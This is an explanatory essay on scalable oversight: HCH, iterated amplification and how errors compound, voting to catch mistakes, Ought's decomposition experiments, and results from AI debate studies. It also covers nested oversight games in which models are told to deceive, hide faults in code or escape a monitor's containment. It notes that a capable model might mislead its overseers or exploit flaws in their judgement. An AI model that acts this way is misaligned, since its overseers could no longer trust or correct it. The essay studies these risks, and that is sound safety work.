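In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (2018) imagines a person called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this the best way he knows to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", though he says it has plenty of problems.

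If every copy of Hugh passes its question on unchanged, nobody ever answers it, so each copy has to do some of the work. Vaniver, a commenter on the post, suggested that Hugh should answer the questions he can and split up the rest. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that he could prove it from three lemmas, and ask for a proof of each. The copy working on the first lemma might then ask for proofs of three smaller ones.

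Without a rule like this, the definition allows more than one answer. If Hugh just repeats what the machine tells him, the machine can give any answer and still be imitating him. Another reader, cousin_it, raised the possibility of an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that endless chains of questions allow more than one solution, and said that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

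Christiano's claim about HCH is a hope rather than a theorem. Any version that people could build would replace the perfect copies of a person with a learning algorithm. It could be at most as capable as that algorithm, and in the best case it would reach that limit while still reflecting the person's considered judgement. He suspected that a version trained to predict what the person would say would fall short of the limit, and that one trained to get good evaluations from the person would probably reach it. He also thought that a more cautious person would make the system safer but less capable.

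### A tree with a budget

cousin_it asked what such a tree could do with ten levels if each person had one day to think and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that this was in the ballpark of going from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also send each other pointers to material elsewhere in the tree. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

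This tree requires about 1.1 billion people to work for a day each, or about three million years of work. An eleventh level would multiply that by ten. Amplification avoids most of this work by having a model answer the subquestions, but the model introduces errors when it learns to imitate the slower process.

A finite tree doesn't have HCH's problem of multiple solutions, but the people at the bottom can't ask anyone for help. After nine splits, every part of the original question has to be small enough for one person to answer in a day, and everything that person needs to know has to fit in the question.

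### Two conditions for safety

In a reply under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post on prover-estimator debate, Irving described amplification and debate as ways of speeding up the evaluation of a large computation. The slow alternative is to follow every branch of the tree. He split the safety of either method into two questions:

1. Are all perturbations of the slow computation safe?
2. Does training produce one of those perturbations?

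A perturbation here is the same tree with some answers changed, as they would be if people or models made mistakes. Training can at best come close to the ideal tree, so it isn't enough for the ideal tree's answer to be safe. If a few wrong subanswers can turn a safe recommendation into a dangerous one, the method fails on the first question, even if training works as well as anyone could expect.

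### How errors add up

Suppose an answer depends on 100 steps, all of which must be right, and people get each step wrong 1% of the time. The whole answer is then right with probability 0.99^100, or 37%.

Now suppose that three people answer each step separately and the next step uses the majority answer. A step fails if at least two of the three are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. All 100 steps are then right 97% of the time, but the process takes three times as much work.

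| Answers per step | Chance that the vote is wrong | 100 steps all right | 1,000 steps all right | 1,000,000 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost never |
| 3 | 0.03% | 97% | 74% | almost never |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 99.997% | 99.97% | 71% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | almost always | 99.999% | 99% |

The number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Even if every step in the tree of 1.1 billion people had to be right, 13 votes per step would let the whole tree succeed 98% of the time.

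This version keeps the number of people low only if all the voters at a step work from the same agreed subanswers. If each voter consulted a separate tree instead, ten levels of three-way votes would multiply the number of people at the bottom by 3^10, or about 59,000.

Requiring every step to be right is also the worst case. A conclusion decided by a lopsided majority of its subanswers, like those with low fractional block sensitivity, can still be right despite quite a few mistakes, even without extra voting.

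### When people share the same mistakes

All the figures in the table assume that when one person gets a step wrong, the others are no more likely to get it wrong too. Suppose instead that some steps mislead everyone, while the remaining mistakes are independent. As before, people get 1% of steps wrong on average, and the answer depends on 100 steps.

| Share of mistakes that everyone makes | Success with three answers per step | Success with unlimited answers per step |
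|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 100% |
| A tenth | 88% | 90% |
| Half | 60% | 61% |
| All | 37% | 37% |

Voting removes mistakes that people make independently, but not mistakes they share. If each step has a 1% chance of a mistake and a tenth of those mistakes are shared, a 1,000-step process succeeds at most 37% of the time, however many people vote. That is about the same success rate as 100 steps without voting.

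A majority vote can also lower accuracy. If 60% of people get a particular question wrong, one randomly chosen person is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

Irving gave his two-part account in reply to a question about this kind of error from Charlie Steiner, who asked what happens if people always rate claims with negative sentiment as improbable and claims with positive sentiment as probable. Irving replied that a systematic bias can make the slow computation itself unsafe, even before training. He thought that some protocols might tolerate certain kinds of systematic error. He worried about automated safety research, which many organisations plan to supervise with methods like these, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. Asking more people who share that optimism whether a scheme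 will work wouldn't correct for it.

### Reliability amplification

Errors accumulate when an answer relies on many assistants. If it relies on ten and each has a 1% chance of failing, the combined system fails about 10% of the time. In 2016, Christiano proposed adding a separate step, reliability amplification, to bring the failure rate back down.

In the simplest version, three copies of the system discuss a question and each propose an answer. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure picks at random from the proposals with the most votes. At best, two good copies always outvote a bad one, and the failure rate falls from ε to about 3ε².

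The vote keeps up with the growth in errors only if the assistants' initial failure rate is low enough. If each assistant fails 0.1% of the time, combining ten raises the rate to about 1%, and the vote lowers it to about 0.03%, so the system becomes both more capable and more reliable. If each assistant fails 1% of the time, combining ten raises the rate to about 10%, and the vote lowers it only to just under 3%, so the next round starts with a higher failure rate than the first. The break-even rate is about a third of 1%. A system above that rate needs more voters or a decomposition that doesn't depend on all ten assistants.

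Christiano's proposal is harder to carry out than ordinary error correction in a computer, because an open question may have many acceptable answers. He gives the example of a system that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies of the system that pick good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, voting can't get the failure rate below 1%. The copies also need roughly equal abilities, since a bad copy that is much more capable than the others could sway the discussion.

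The proposal also assumes that failures occur at random. On a question that the system usually gets wrong, reliability amplification has the same effect as the 101 voters above.

### Experiments with people

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, spent several years testing whether people can solve problems by breaking them into subquestions. According to its *What we do and why* (2019), participants first broke up tasks and combined the results, but any task of interesting complexity needed an extremely large tree. In March 2019 Ought switched to having participants break up the evaluation of answers that experts had already produced.

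In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other tried to make a wrong answer sound plausible. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new round in which another judge chose between two experts' answers.

These trees became too large as well. In one extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments covering 42 subquestions, and after more than two months they still had no answer to the main question. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single path to explore, much as in a debate. It also concluded that several people would have to answer each subquestion, because even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text. At that point, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

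Ought (2020) followed this with a smaller, more controlled test based on film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a true or false claim about it, and had to be at least 90% sure which it was. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations to undermine it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if the combined estimates supported every step.

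The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations, and at depth 2, the argument also had subclaims.

| Depth | Average steps | True claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8% | 55% |
| 1 | 1 | 36% | 65% |
| 2 | 4.2 | 42% | 69% |

The improvement with depth is weak evidence. For each depth separately, Ought chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the results, and it said the results don't show whether depths 1 and 2 differ significantly. Other rules gave an accuracy of 59% or 55% at depth 2. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

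At depth 2, the procedure accepted only one of 25 false claims, but it rejected 14 of 24 true ones. If the steps were independent, accepting 42% of true claims over 4.2 steps would mean a sound step passed about 81% of the time. An argument with 20 such steps would pass less than 2% of the time. The judges weren't responsible for all of these failures, since some claims were ambiguous and some arguments were badly made.

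Different judges probably made some of the same mistakes. Under a more lenient rule, nine false claims passed, and for eight of them Ought thought the judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the reviewer was glad the film was spreading, but not that the political statement was the reason. The second expert could reply only with quotations, so they had no way to point out that evidence was missing.

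### Summarising books

OpenAI researchers tried a simpler kind of tree in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A model summarised sections of a book, then summarised the summaries, until it had a summary of the whole book. They described this as a special case of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition, so nobody had to work out how to split up the task. Training began with the smallest pieces instead of using the entire tree. The lower-level summaries could also help a person evaluate the higher-level ones without reading the book.

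A tree of summaries can lose important details at each level. If each level keeps a detail 90% of the time, the detail survives three levels 73% of the time. A person who relies on the lower-level summaries can't notice a detail that those summaries omit. A book summary can still be useful with such gaps, so success at summarising books is weak evidence of success at tasks like proofs, where one missing step may make the whole result worthless.

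### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested a task of that kind. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests in 2025, language models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as the number of disks increased.

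Meyerson and colleagues used a separate model call for each move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. Several calls answered the same step, and sampling continued until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins the vote with probability

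1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The k needed for a given chance of overall success grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. The expected cost of the whole task is approximately

c × s × k / (v × (2p − 1)),

where c is the cost of one answer and v is the share of answers that pass a basic check. The table applies these formulas to the 20-disk puzzle, with a 95% chance of getting every move right and all answers passing the check.

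| Chance that one answer is right (p) | Lead needed (k) | Average answers per step | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 million |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 | 4.3 million |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 10.5 million |
| 60% | 42 | 210 | 220 million |

The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, with k = 3, and completed the puzzle without a wrong move. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost thousands of dollars more because of the number of calls, even if it never made a mistake.

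The cost stays low only if each call handles a small step. If one call produces m moves, two calls agree only if all m moves match, and the cost rises in proportion to 1/p^(m−1). At p = 99%, giving each call 1,000 moves instead of one would make the task about 17,000 times as expensive.

Shared errors appeared even in this very uniform task. When the model's answer ran past about 700 tokens (word fragments), it was wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter answers. Meyerson and colleagues therefore threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. Without strict filtering, both were wrong much more often. One step took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

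A single step where the model usually gives the same wrong answer could have ruined the result. If the model gave the right answer to a step 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the vote with k = 3 would get that step right only 23% of the time, and raising k to 10 would reduce this to less than 2%.

The puzzle also has several features that most hard questions lack:

- The researchers supplied the strategy, so no call had to work out a plan.
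- The position of 20 disks is a complete and short description of everything the next call needs to know.
- Each step has one right answer, so a program can count votes by looking for exact matches.
- The researchers knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure the model's error rate on a sample and choose k before paying for the full run.

Meyerson and colleagues say their experiment tests execution, and they leave insight to future work. They also tried having models propose ways to split a task and then vote on the proposals, and they call the early results on multiplying large numbers promising. But multiplication still has a single right answer and a way to split it up that people have known for centuries.

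### Whether hard questions can be broken up

The case for decomposition is that people already solve hard problems in small steps. In Vaniver's example, a mathematician needs to see only which lemmas would be enough, not the whole proof at once. Meyerson and colleagues argue more generally that everything a language model does already breaks down into basic processor operations. They hope that, at some level between those operations and the whole problem, the pieces still make sense in words. They leave open which tasks would be hard to break down this way, and whether finding a good decomposition might sometimes take an infeasible amount of computation.

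That second possibility matters a great deal for the argument. The processor operations show that a decomposition exists, but nobody could check a policy recommendation by reading them. For oversight, someone has to find a decomposition into pieces that a person can judge.

The doubts are mostly about understanding that takes a long time to build. When Christiano suggested that his ten-level tree might reach general relativity, cousin_it objected that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like for people at different levels. A physicist who has spent years on a subject can quickly see which approach is worth trying. In the tree, a newcomer would have to get that judgment from notes they could absorb in a day along with the question.

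Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to the scheme as a whole. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he wrote that Christiano's replies tended to answer one difficulty in a way that made others worse. He couldn't see any concrete setup in which all the parts worked at once. The error rates above are a small example of such a conflict. Smaller steps are easier to get right, but the problem takes more of them, and each person sees less of it.

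Some knowledge may not have a short justification. In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes cites Christiano's example of unsupervised translation. A model that learns a language only from large amounts of untranslated text may know what a phrase means because of faint patterns across millions of sentences. No small set of those sentences would convince someone who doesn't speak the language. Barnes allows that cases like this might be relatively rare.

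Ought ran into a much milder version of this problem with its film reviews. One reviewer described a woman's bad day, including a racist at the nursing home where she works, a traffic jam and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her new book. No single sentence is much evidence of whether the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is clearly favourable. Judges who saw only short quotations therefore had little evidence of the reviewer's opinion. Such indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to six of the 12 cases in which the lenient rule rejected a true claim. Ought expected larger trees to handle these nuances better, but the arguments in this experiment never went deeper than two levels.

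## Errors over repeated steps of amplification and training

Voting can protect a single tree of subquestions from independent mistakes, but amplification uses many trees, one after another. A developer trains a model on one tree's answers, uses that model to answer the subquestions in the next tree, and repeats. Errors from each step carry over into the next. HCH describes what this process would approach if each trained model reproduced its tree's answers perfectly.

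### Four processes running at once

Christiano and colleagues ran the cycle with two models. One, X, answers questions. The other, H′, imitates the expert's part of the work, which is choosing subquestions and combining the replies. Four processes run in parallel:

1. The expert answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the program records each choice the expert makes.
2. H′ learns to predict those choices.
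3. H′ and X together answer many more questions without the expert.
4. X learns to give the same answers directly.

H′ has to keep learning throughout training because X's replies change as X improves. H′ still needs few examples, since splitting a question is easier than solving it. The five toy tasks each took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the expert. Generating the answers X learns from roughly doubled the computation per question.

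X doesn't learn to follow the decomposition, so it may solve the task in a completely different way. This makes it fast, but it also means nobody can check one of its answers by reading through the tree.

### The argument by induction

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a post critical of the method, defines each model A[n+1] as the distilled version of a person working with A[n]. The safety argument is an induction. If the person and A[n] are both aligned (they try to do what people want), the two working together should be aligned as well. If training also copies their behaviour faithfully, A[n+1] is aligned too, and the same reasoning applies to every later model.

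The post assumes, among other things, that amplification robustly preserves alignment and that at least some people can keep applying it until the system is as capable as they need. Its author has no real objection to the distillation step but notes that it could introduce small errors.

Those small errors matter because induction needs a property that every step preserves. Alignment in every case would hold through any number of steps, but if one model is aligned in all but 0.1% of cases, the next might be aligned in all but 0.3%, and the one after that in all but 1%.

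A model may also behave well only because it is too weak to behave badly. If A[3] has never been able to mislead its overseers, its good record doesn't show what a more capable model with the same aims would do. The induction requires a property that persists as capability grows, and good behaviour may not persist.

### What the 2018 experiments tested

The 2018 experiments show that the cycle can be stable when nobody supplies the right answers. X started by answering at random and learned from a target that depended on X itself, so training could have gone wrong in many ways. To steady it, Christiano and colleagues generated the answers with a running average of X's recent versions.

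They also broke down accuracy by depth for the task of applying a shuffle many times. At each depth, X was less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system was slightly less accurate than X was one level below, because it needed several of X's answers to be right. Accuracy therefore dropped twice per level, first when the amplified system combined X's answers and again when X learned to imitate the results.

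The conditions were very favourable in other respects:

- The expert was a program that never split a question badly. The simplest questions, such as where one shuffle sends an item, always got a correct answer, so the cycle had a reliable supply of truth at the bottom.
- The researchers chose questions so that X also practised the subquestions. In a realistic setting, the designer would have to work out which subquestions will come up.
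- X learned by copying answers. In many important applications, they expected to train a model with rewards based on the amplified system's judgement, which gives it more opportunity to exploit mistakes in that judgement.

Accuracy and alignment also could not differ on these tasks, because a model that shuffles 64 items correctly has done everything anyone wanted from it. The experiments therefore tested the induction only for accuracy.

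### How a small loss grows

Errors can compound quickly in the shuffle task because each doubling of the number of shuffles requires two correct answers from X. If each distillation also makes a random fraction δ of the answers wrong, accuracy after d levels is (1 − δ)^(2^d − 1).

| Loss per distillation (δ) | 5 levels (up to 63 shuffles) | 10 levels (up to 2,047) | 20 levels (up to 2.1 million) |
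|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 36% | almost 0 |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 90% | almost 0 |
| 0.0001% | 99.997% | 99.9% | 35% |

The experiment went up to 63 shuffles, where a loss of 0.1% would hardly be noticeable. The same loss would ruin the method at ten levels, so good results at five levels are weak evidence about longer chains unless someone also measures the loss per level.

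Further training can reduce the loss by making X match its target more closely, and for an exact task like this one the loss can become very small. A model can even become more accurate than the answers it learned from, if their mistakes are random and the correct answers follow a pattern. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on its own unchecked answers to multiple-choice questions. Its average score rose from 52.6% to 59.2%, compared with 61.9% after training on correct answers. Some of that gain may come from practice with the format, but the result shows that distillation need not lower accuracy.

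### What would have to correct the errors

Christiano's reliability amplification can keep errors under control only if distillation adds few enough new ones. With ten assistants per answer, a three-way vote and independent failures, amplification reduces a failure rate of 0.1% to about 0.03%, but training the next model by distillation then adds new errors.

If that loss is 0.05% each time, the failure rate settles at about 0.06% and stays there however many turns follow. The most that this vote can absorb is just under 0.09%. At 0.1%, the failure rate never settles:

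| Model in the series | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.10% |
| 5th | 0.18% |
| 10th | 0.28% |
| 14th | 1.0% |
| 16th | 13% |
| 17th | 84% |

A developer who stopped testing at the tenth model would see a failure rate below 0.3% and might reasonably expect the eleventh to be fine. The eleventh would be fine, but the seventeenth would be useless. Adding voters would raise the limit, and mistakes shared among them would lower it.

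Another proposed corrective is to inspect the model itself. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a person examines the current model, with that model's help, whenever the training target changes. This could catch faults that don't show up in the answers, but it could miss a fault that also distorts the model's help.

Outside information can also stop errors from building up. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that when a small language model, OPT-125m, learned from earlier models' text, keeping 10% original data was associated with better predictions. Error can stay bounded if the training set keeps all real and synthetic data from every generation, but models trained on fixed-size samples of that data can still degrade. Amplification involves a person at every step, which should help, although the 2018 implementation handed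 most of that person's work to H′.

Rare cases may disappear from the data first. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), replacing earlier data with generated samples can remove unusual patterns, so tests based on the narrower data can miss failures involving them. A chain's measured failure rate could stay low partly because the tests no longer contain the hard cases.

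### A newer test of the cycle

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, ran a similar cycle and deliberately introduced faults. They trained a small model to solve short problems, combined its answers into training answers for longer problems, and repeated the process. On two of the three toy tasks, training the model on its own direct answers to the longer problems brought little or no improvement, so combining the short answers clearly helped.

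One task was to find a route through a series of connected rooms. After 12 rounds, a model that had started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on grids of two to 13 rooms. A model that had started at 79.9% averaged only 19.4%. If the starting models had solved each room separately, with independent errors, they would have averaged about 96% and 25%. Both trained models did worse than that, which suggests that the repeated training added errors to those they began with.

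The second fault was a bad rule for combining answers. In long additions, the program added blocks of digits separately and joined the results, which is wrong whenever a digit must be carried between blocks. Accuracy rose at first and then fell. Removing sums with such carries from training let accuracy improve again, and the model could even solve many of the removed sums.

Filtering worked much less well on the third task, finding the longest run of one repeated symbol in a string. The rule compared the longest runs in two halves, so it missed any longer run that crossed the middle. Removing the wrong answers left the model with no examples of such runs. The model's overall accuracy was high, but its accuracy was almost zero when the crossing run was three symbols longer than any run in either half. Cleaner training data can't fix this kind of gap, so the model needs examples from another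 source.

Shin and colleagues found the same kinds of failure in short programming tasks and in questions that require several facts to answer. Composed answers were still more accurate than the model's direct ones, and brief training on them provided a useful starting point for reinforcement learning.

### Chains of overseers

Some plans to supervise very capable AI systems also rely on repeated steps. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call this nested scalable oversight and try to estimate how often it would work.

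They had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent:

- **Mafia:** five players try to identify a sixth who is secretly working against them.
- **Debate:** two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and the overseer is the judge.
- **Code review:** the overseer checks programs for deliberately hidden faults.
- **Containment exercise:** in a role-played scenario, a monitor tries to keep an AI system under control, and a third model decides what happens.

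Each model received one Elo score as an overseer and another as an opponent. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two players' scores. If the opponent is D points ahead, the overseer wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)), so a player 400 points ahead wins ten games out of 11. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots.

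They expected skill at a game to be flat for models too weak to play it, rise in a straight line as models got stronger, and level off once players couldn't improve. A simple counting game with a known best strategy roughly followed this pattern. For the four oversight games, they fitted either a straight line or a line with one or both flat parts, whichever described the data best without unnecessary complexity.

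| Game | Overseer's skill as ability rises | Opponent's skill as ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Code review | Rises slowly | Rises faster | 10.0% |
| Containment exercise | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The last column assumes the best number of levels for each game. Debate's 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, though it is much higher than the figures for the other games. More capable judges did better on three of the four question sets, but hardly any better on the fourth, BoolQ.

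### The best number of levels

Adding levels makes each overseer's job easier, but every level has to succeed. Suppose that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability for both sides. Let G be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final opponent, and let a be the overseer's advantage in the game over an equally able opponent. With n equal levels, the opponent is ahead by G/n − a points at each one. The whole chain succeeds with probability

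(1 + 10^((G/n − a)/400))^(−n).

For example, take a gap of 800 points and an advantage of 400:

| Levels (n) | Opponent's lead at each level | Success at each level | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | −133 | 68% | 32% |
| 4 | −200 | 76% | 33% |
| 5 | −240 | 80% | 33% |
| 10 | −320 | 86% | 23% |
| 20 | −360 | 89% | 9% |

Four levels work best, and five are almost as good. Beyond that, more levels hardly improve the odds at each step, because the overseer would lose one game in 11 even against an opponent of equal ability. With 20 levels, the chain is almost as likely to fail as with one, and with enough levels it is almost certain to fail, so adding levels indefinitely gives no guarantee.

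If the overseer has no advantage over an equal opponent, one level is always best. With a 400-point gap, for example, one level succeeds 9% of the time and two levels succeed 6% of the time. When the game strongly favours the overseer, Engels and colleagues show that the best number of levels for a gap of G points approaches G × ln(10)/400, which is between four and five for an 800-point gap.

In this example, the chance of failure is 67% even with the best number of levels, so improving the game matters far more than choosing the right number of levels. Reducing the chance of failure to 1% would take an advantage of about 1,240 points, at which an overseer would lose only about one game in 1,250 against an equally able opponent.

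A developer may also have to run such a chain repeatedly, such as once for each new generation of models. If a single failure would be permanent and each chain has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of avoiding failure drops to about half after 69 chains.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula multiplies the levels' success rates, which assumes that the levels are independent. In the four-level example, each level succeeds 76% of the time, so the formula estimates that the whole chain succeeds 33% of the time. Without that assumption, the chain's success rate could be anywhere from 4%, if failures at different levels never coincided, to 76%, if the same weakness caused every failure. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependencies between real levels could make errors either compound or shrink.

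The estimates also assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the data without levelling off. The models' general scores ranged from 1103 to 1377, a span of 274 points, so a chain that covers 400 points has to include a model outside that range. The scores are also an imperfect measure of ability, since people may prefer a chatbot for its style.

It is also unclear how well the games represent real oversight. Researchers told the models to deceive, and a model that learned deception in training might behave differently. The hidden faults in the programs were often obvious to people. More capable models produced more faults that worked, but these were no harder for the overseer to spot. In the containment exercise, describing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. Engels and colleagues call for tests in more realistic settings, including actual training.

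A more basic problem is that the calculation treats the defeated opponent as a trusted overseer for the next level. Beating a model at Mafia or spotting one hidden fault doesn't make that model trustworthy. Someone would still have to train it and check that the training had worked, which brings back the distillation loss.

### Chains with actual training

Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a chain of this kind, using models from Qwen3-0.6B up to Qwen3-14B. Each model taught the next. A small network estimated from the teacher's internal activity whether each answer was right, and answers that looked unreliable were removed. With this filtering, the gains compounded along the chain, and the result was better than when the smallest model taught the largest directly.

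Direct teaching already worked well. The smallest model answered only 52.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but 98% of the answers that passed the filter were correct. Training the largest model on the filtered answers raised its score from 79.4% to 87.1%, about the same score as it reached when trained on correct answers. Training on unfiltered answers raised it to 86.0%. On a hard set of mathematics problems, only 69% of the answers that passed a similar filter were correct.

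These results are encouraging about accidental errors, but they don't test deliberate ones, because none of the teachers was trying to pass on a mistake. The filter also has to learn from questions with known answers. It worked on new questions in the same format but became less reliable when the format changed. The largest model was already much better than its first teacher before training, so the experiment mostly shows that a capable model can benefit from a weak teacher's correct answers.

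## What experiments show about the number of debate rounds

Most experiments with AI debaters have used one to six rounds. In the clearest comparisons, judges did about as well after the first round or two as after later ones, and some weaker judges did worse in longer debates. But these debates were mostly free-form, and the debaters didn't have to narrow a claim down to something the judge could check, so they differ a great deal from the debates in the proofs.

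### Four pixels or six

In the 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, two players saw an image of a handwritten digit, and each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely. They then argued without language, by taking turns revealing single pixels to a judge that couldn't see the rest of the image. The judge was an image classifier trained on random pixels, and it picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. Each player had two turns in the four-pixel game and three in the six-pixel game.

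Given random pixels, the judge identified the digit 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six. When the players chose the pixels, the honest player won 85.2% of the time with four and 88.9% with six, even though winning required beating all nine possible lies about an image. The third exchange therefore raised the honest player's win rate by only 3.7 percentage points.

Adding an exchange, which takes the game from four pixels to six, helped the honest player more when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance. The honest player then won 59.7% of four-pixel games and 74.4% of six-pixel games, a difference of 14.7 points. Making the liar commit to a digit helped more than the extra exchange, raising the honest player's win rate in the four-pixel game by 25.5 points.

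These players were much stronger than most later debaters, because a search program simulated 10,000 continuations before each move. They also couldn't misreport the pixels, so every extra turn gave the judge new and true evidence, which an extra turn of argument may not do.

### Stories that the judge can't read

Later experiments used debates in natural language, many of them on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. The debaters can read a long story and the judge can't, so the judge depends on their arguments and quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes two early versions from 2022 with human debaters. One gave the debaters a single turn and the other gave them two, and neither significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

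*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports better results with human debaters. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% under consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. With AI debaters, the figures were 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy. A second round is of little use when debaters don't answer each other, and the judges rated the AI debaters lower than people for engaging with their opponents' arguments, at 1.6 out of 5 compared with 2.5.

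Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) say in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that the judges in that experiment sometimes ended a debate too early. When judges decide when to stop, they may keep going on the hardest questions, so comparing their accuracy in long and short debates doesn't show the effect of the extra rounds.

Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and fixed the number of rounds at three, with at most 150 words per argument. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, up from 60% when they saw only the question, and model judges improved from 48% to 76%.

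An appendix to the same paper reports a test of debates lasting one to six rounds on 400 questions. The debaters were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, and each used the most persuasive of 16 drafts. Accuracy stayed high as rounds were added when GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge, but fell significantly after the second round when the judge was the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. The best results came after one or two rounds. The researchers kept three rounds in their other experiments so that one debater could criticise in round two and the other could respond in round three.

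Consultancy became more accurate with more rounds, even without an opponent. Khan and colleagues suggest that a judge who asks more questions becomes less inclined to defer to the consultant.

Adding judges helped much more than adding rounds. When Khan and colleagues pooled six human judges' votes on each question, accuracy in debates rose to as much as 98%, although the test had only 47 questions.

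### Problems that the judge can see in full

If the judge can't see the story, a debate may help just by giving the judge quotations from it. Kenton and colleagues therefore included mathematics, logic and science questions, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. They tested nine tasks, with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, argued both sides, and four models of varying strength judged.

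Cutting the debate from three rounds to one, which removed two rounds of replies, had no significant effect on how well the judges did. In the one-round debates, the two sides wrote their opening statements at the same time, so neither could reply to the other. On questions that didn't involve a text hidden from the judges, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran a more detailed test with newer models. One model, the proposer, solved a problem, and another, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. The judge then decided whether the solution was right. In the full version, both models made two more rounds of speeches before the judge decided. The test used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that transforms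 one coloured grid into another.

They scored the judges with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. For one pair of Qwen models on the programming problems, the results were:

- 0.661 when the judge saw only the solution
- 0.692 when the proposer also defended it
- 0.846 when the judge saw the solution and the critic's opening
- 0.833 after the full debate

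Full debate beat the one-sided defence for three of the five pairs of models. For those three, the full debate and the critic's opening led to the same verdict 94–99% of the time, so the extra rounds could have changed accuracy by at most six points either way. Debate of any length had no measurable benefit for the other two pairs, though the tests could have missed a benefit of three to five points.

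In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the judges often repeated what the critic said without checking it. The longer debates made them check more. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the share in which the judge did its own checking rose from 16% after the critic's opening to 31% after the full debate for one pair, and from 25% to 53% for the other. The judges still didn't become measurably more accurate, probably because these critics were no better than the judges at recognising wrong solutions.

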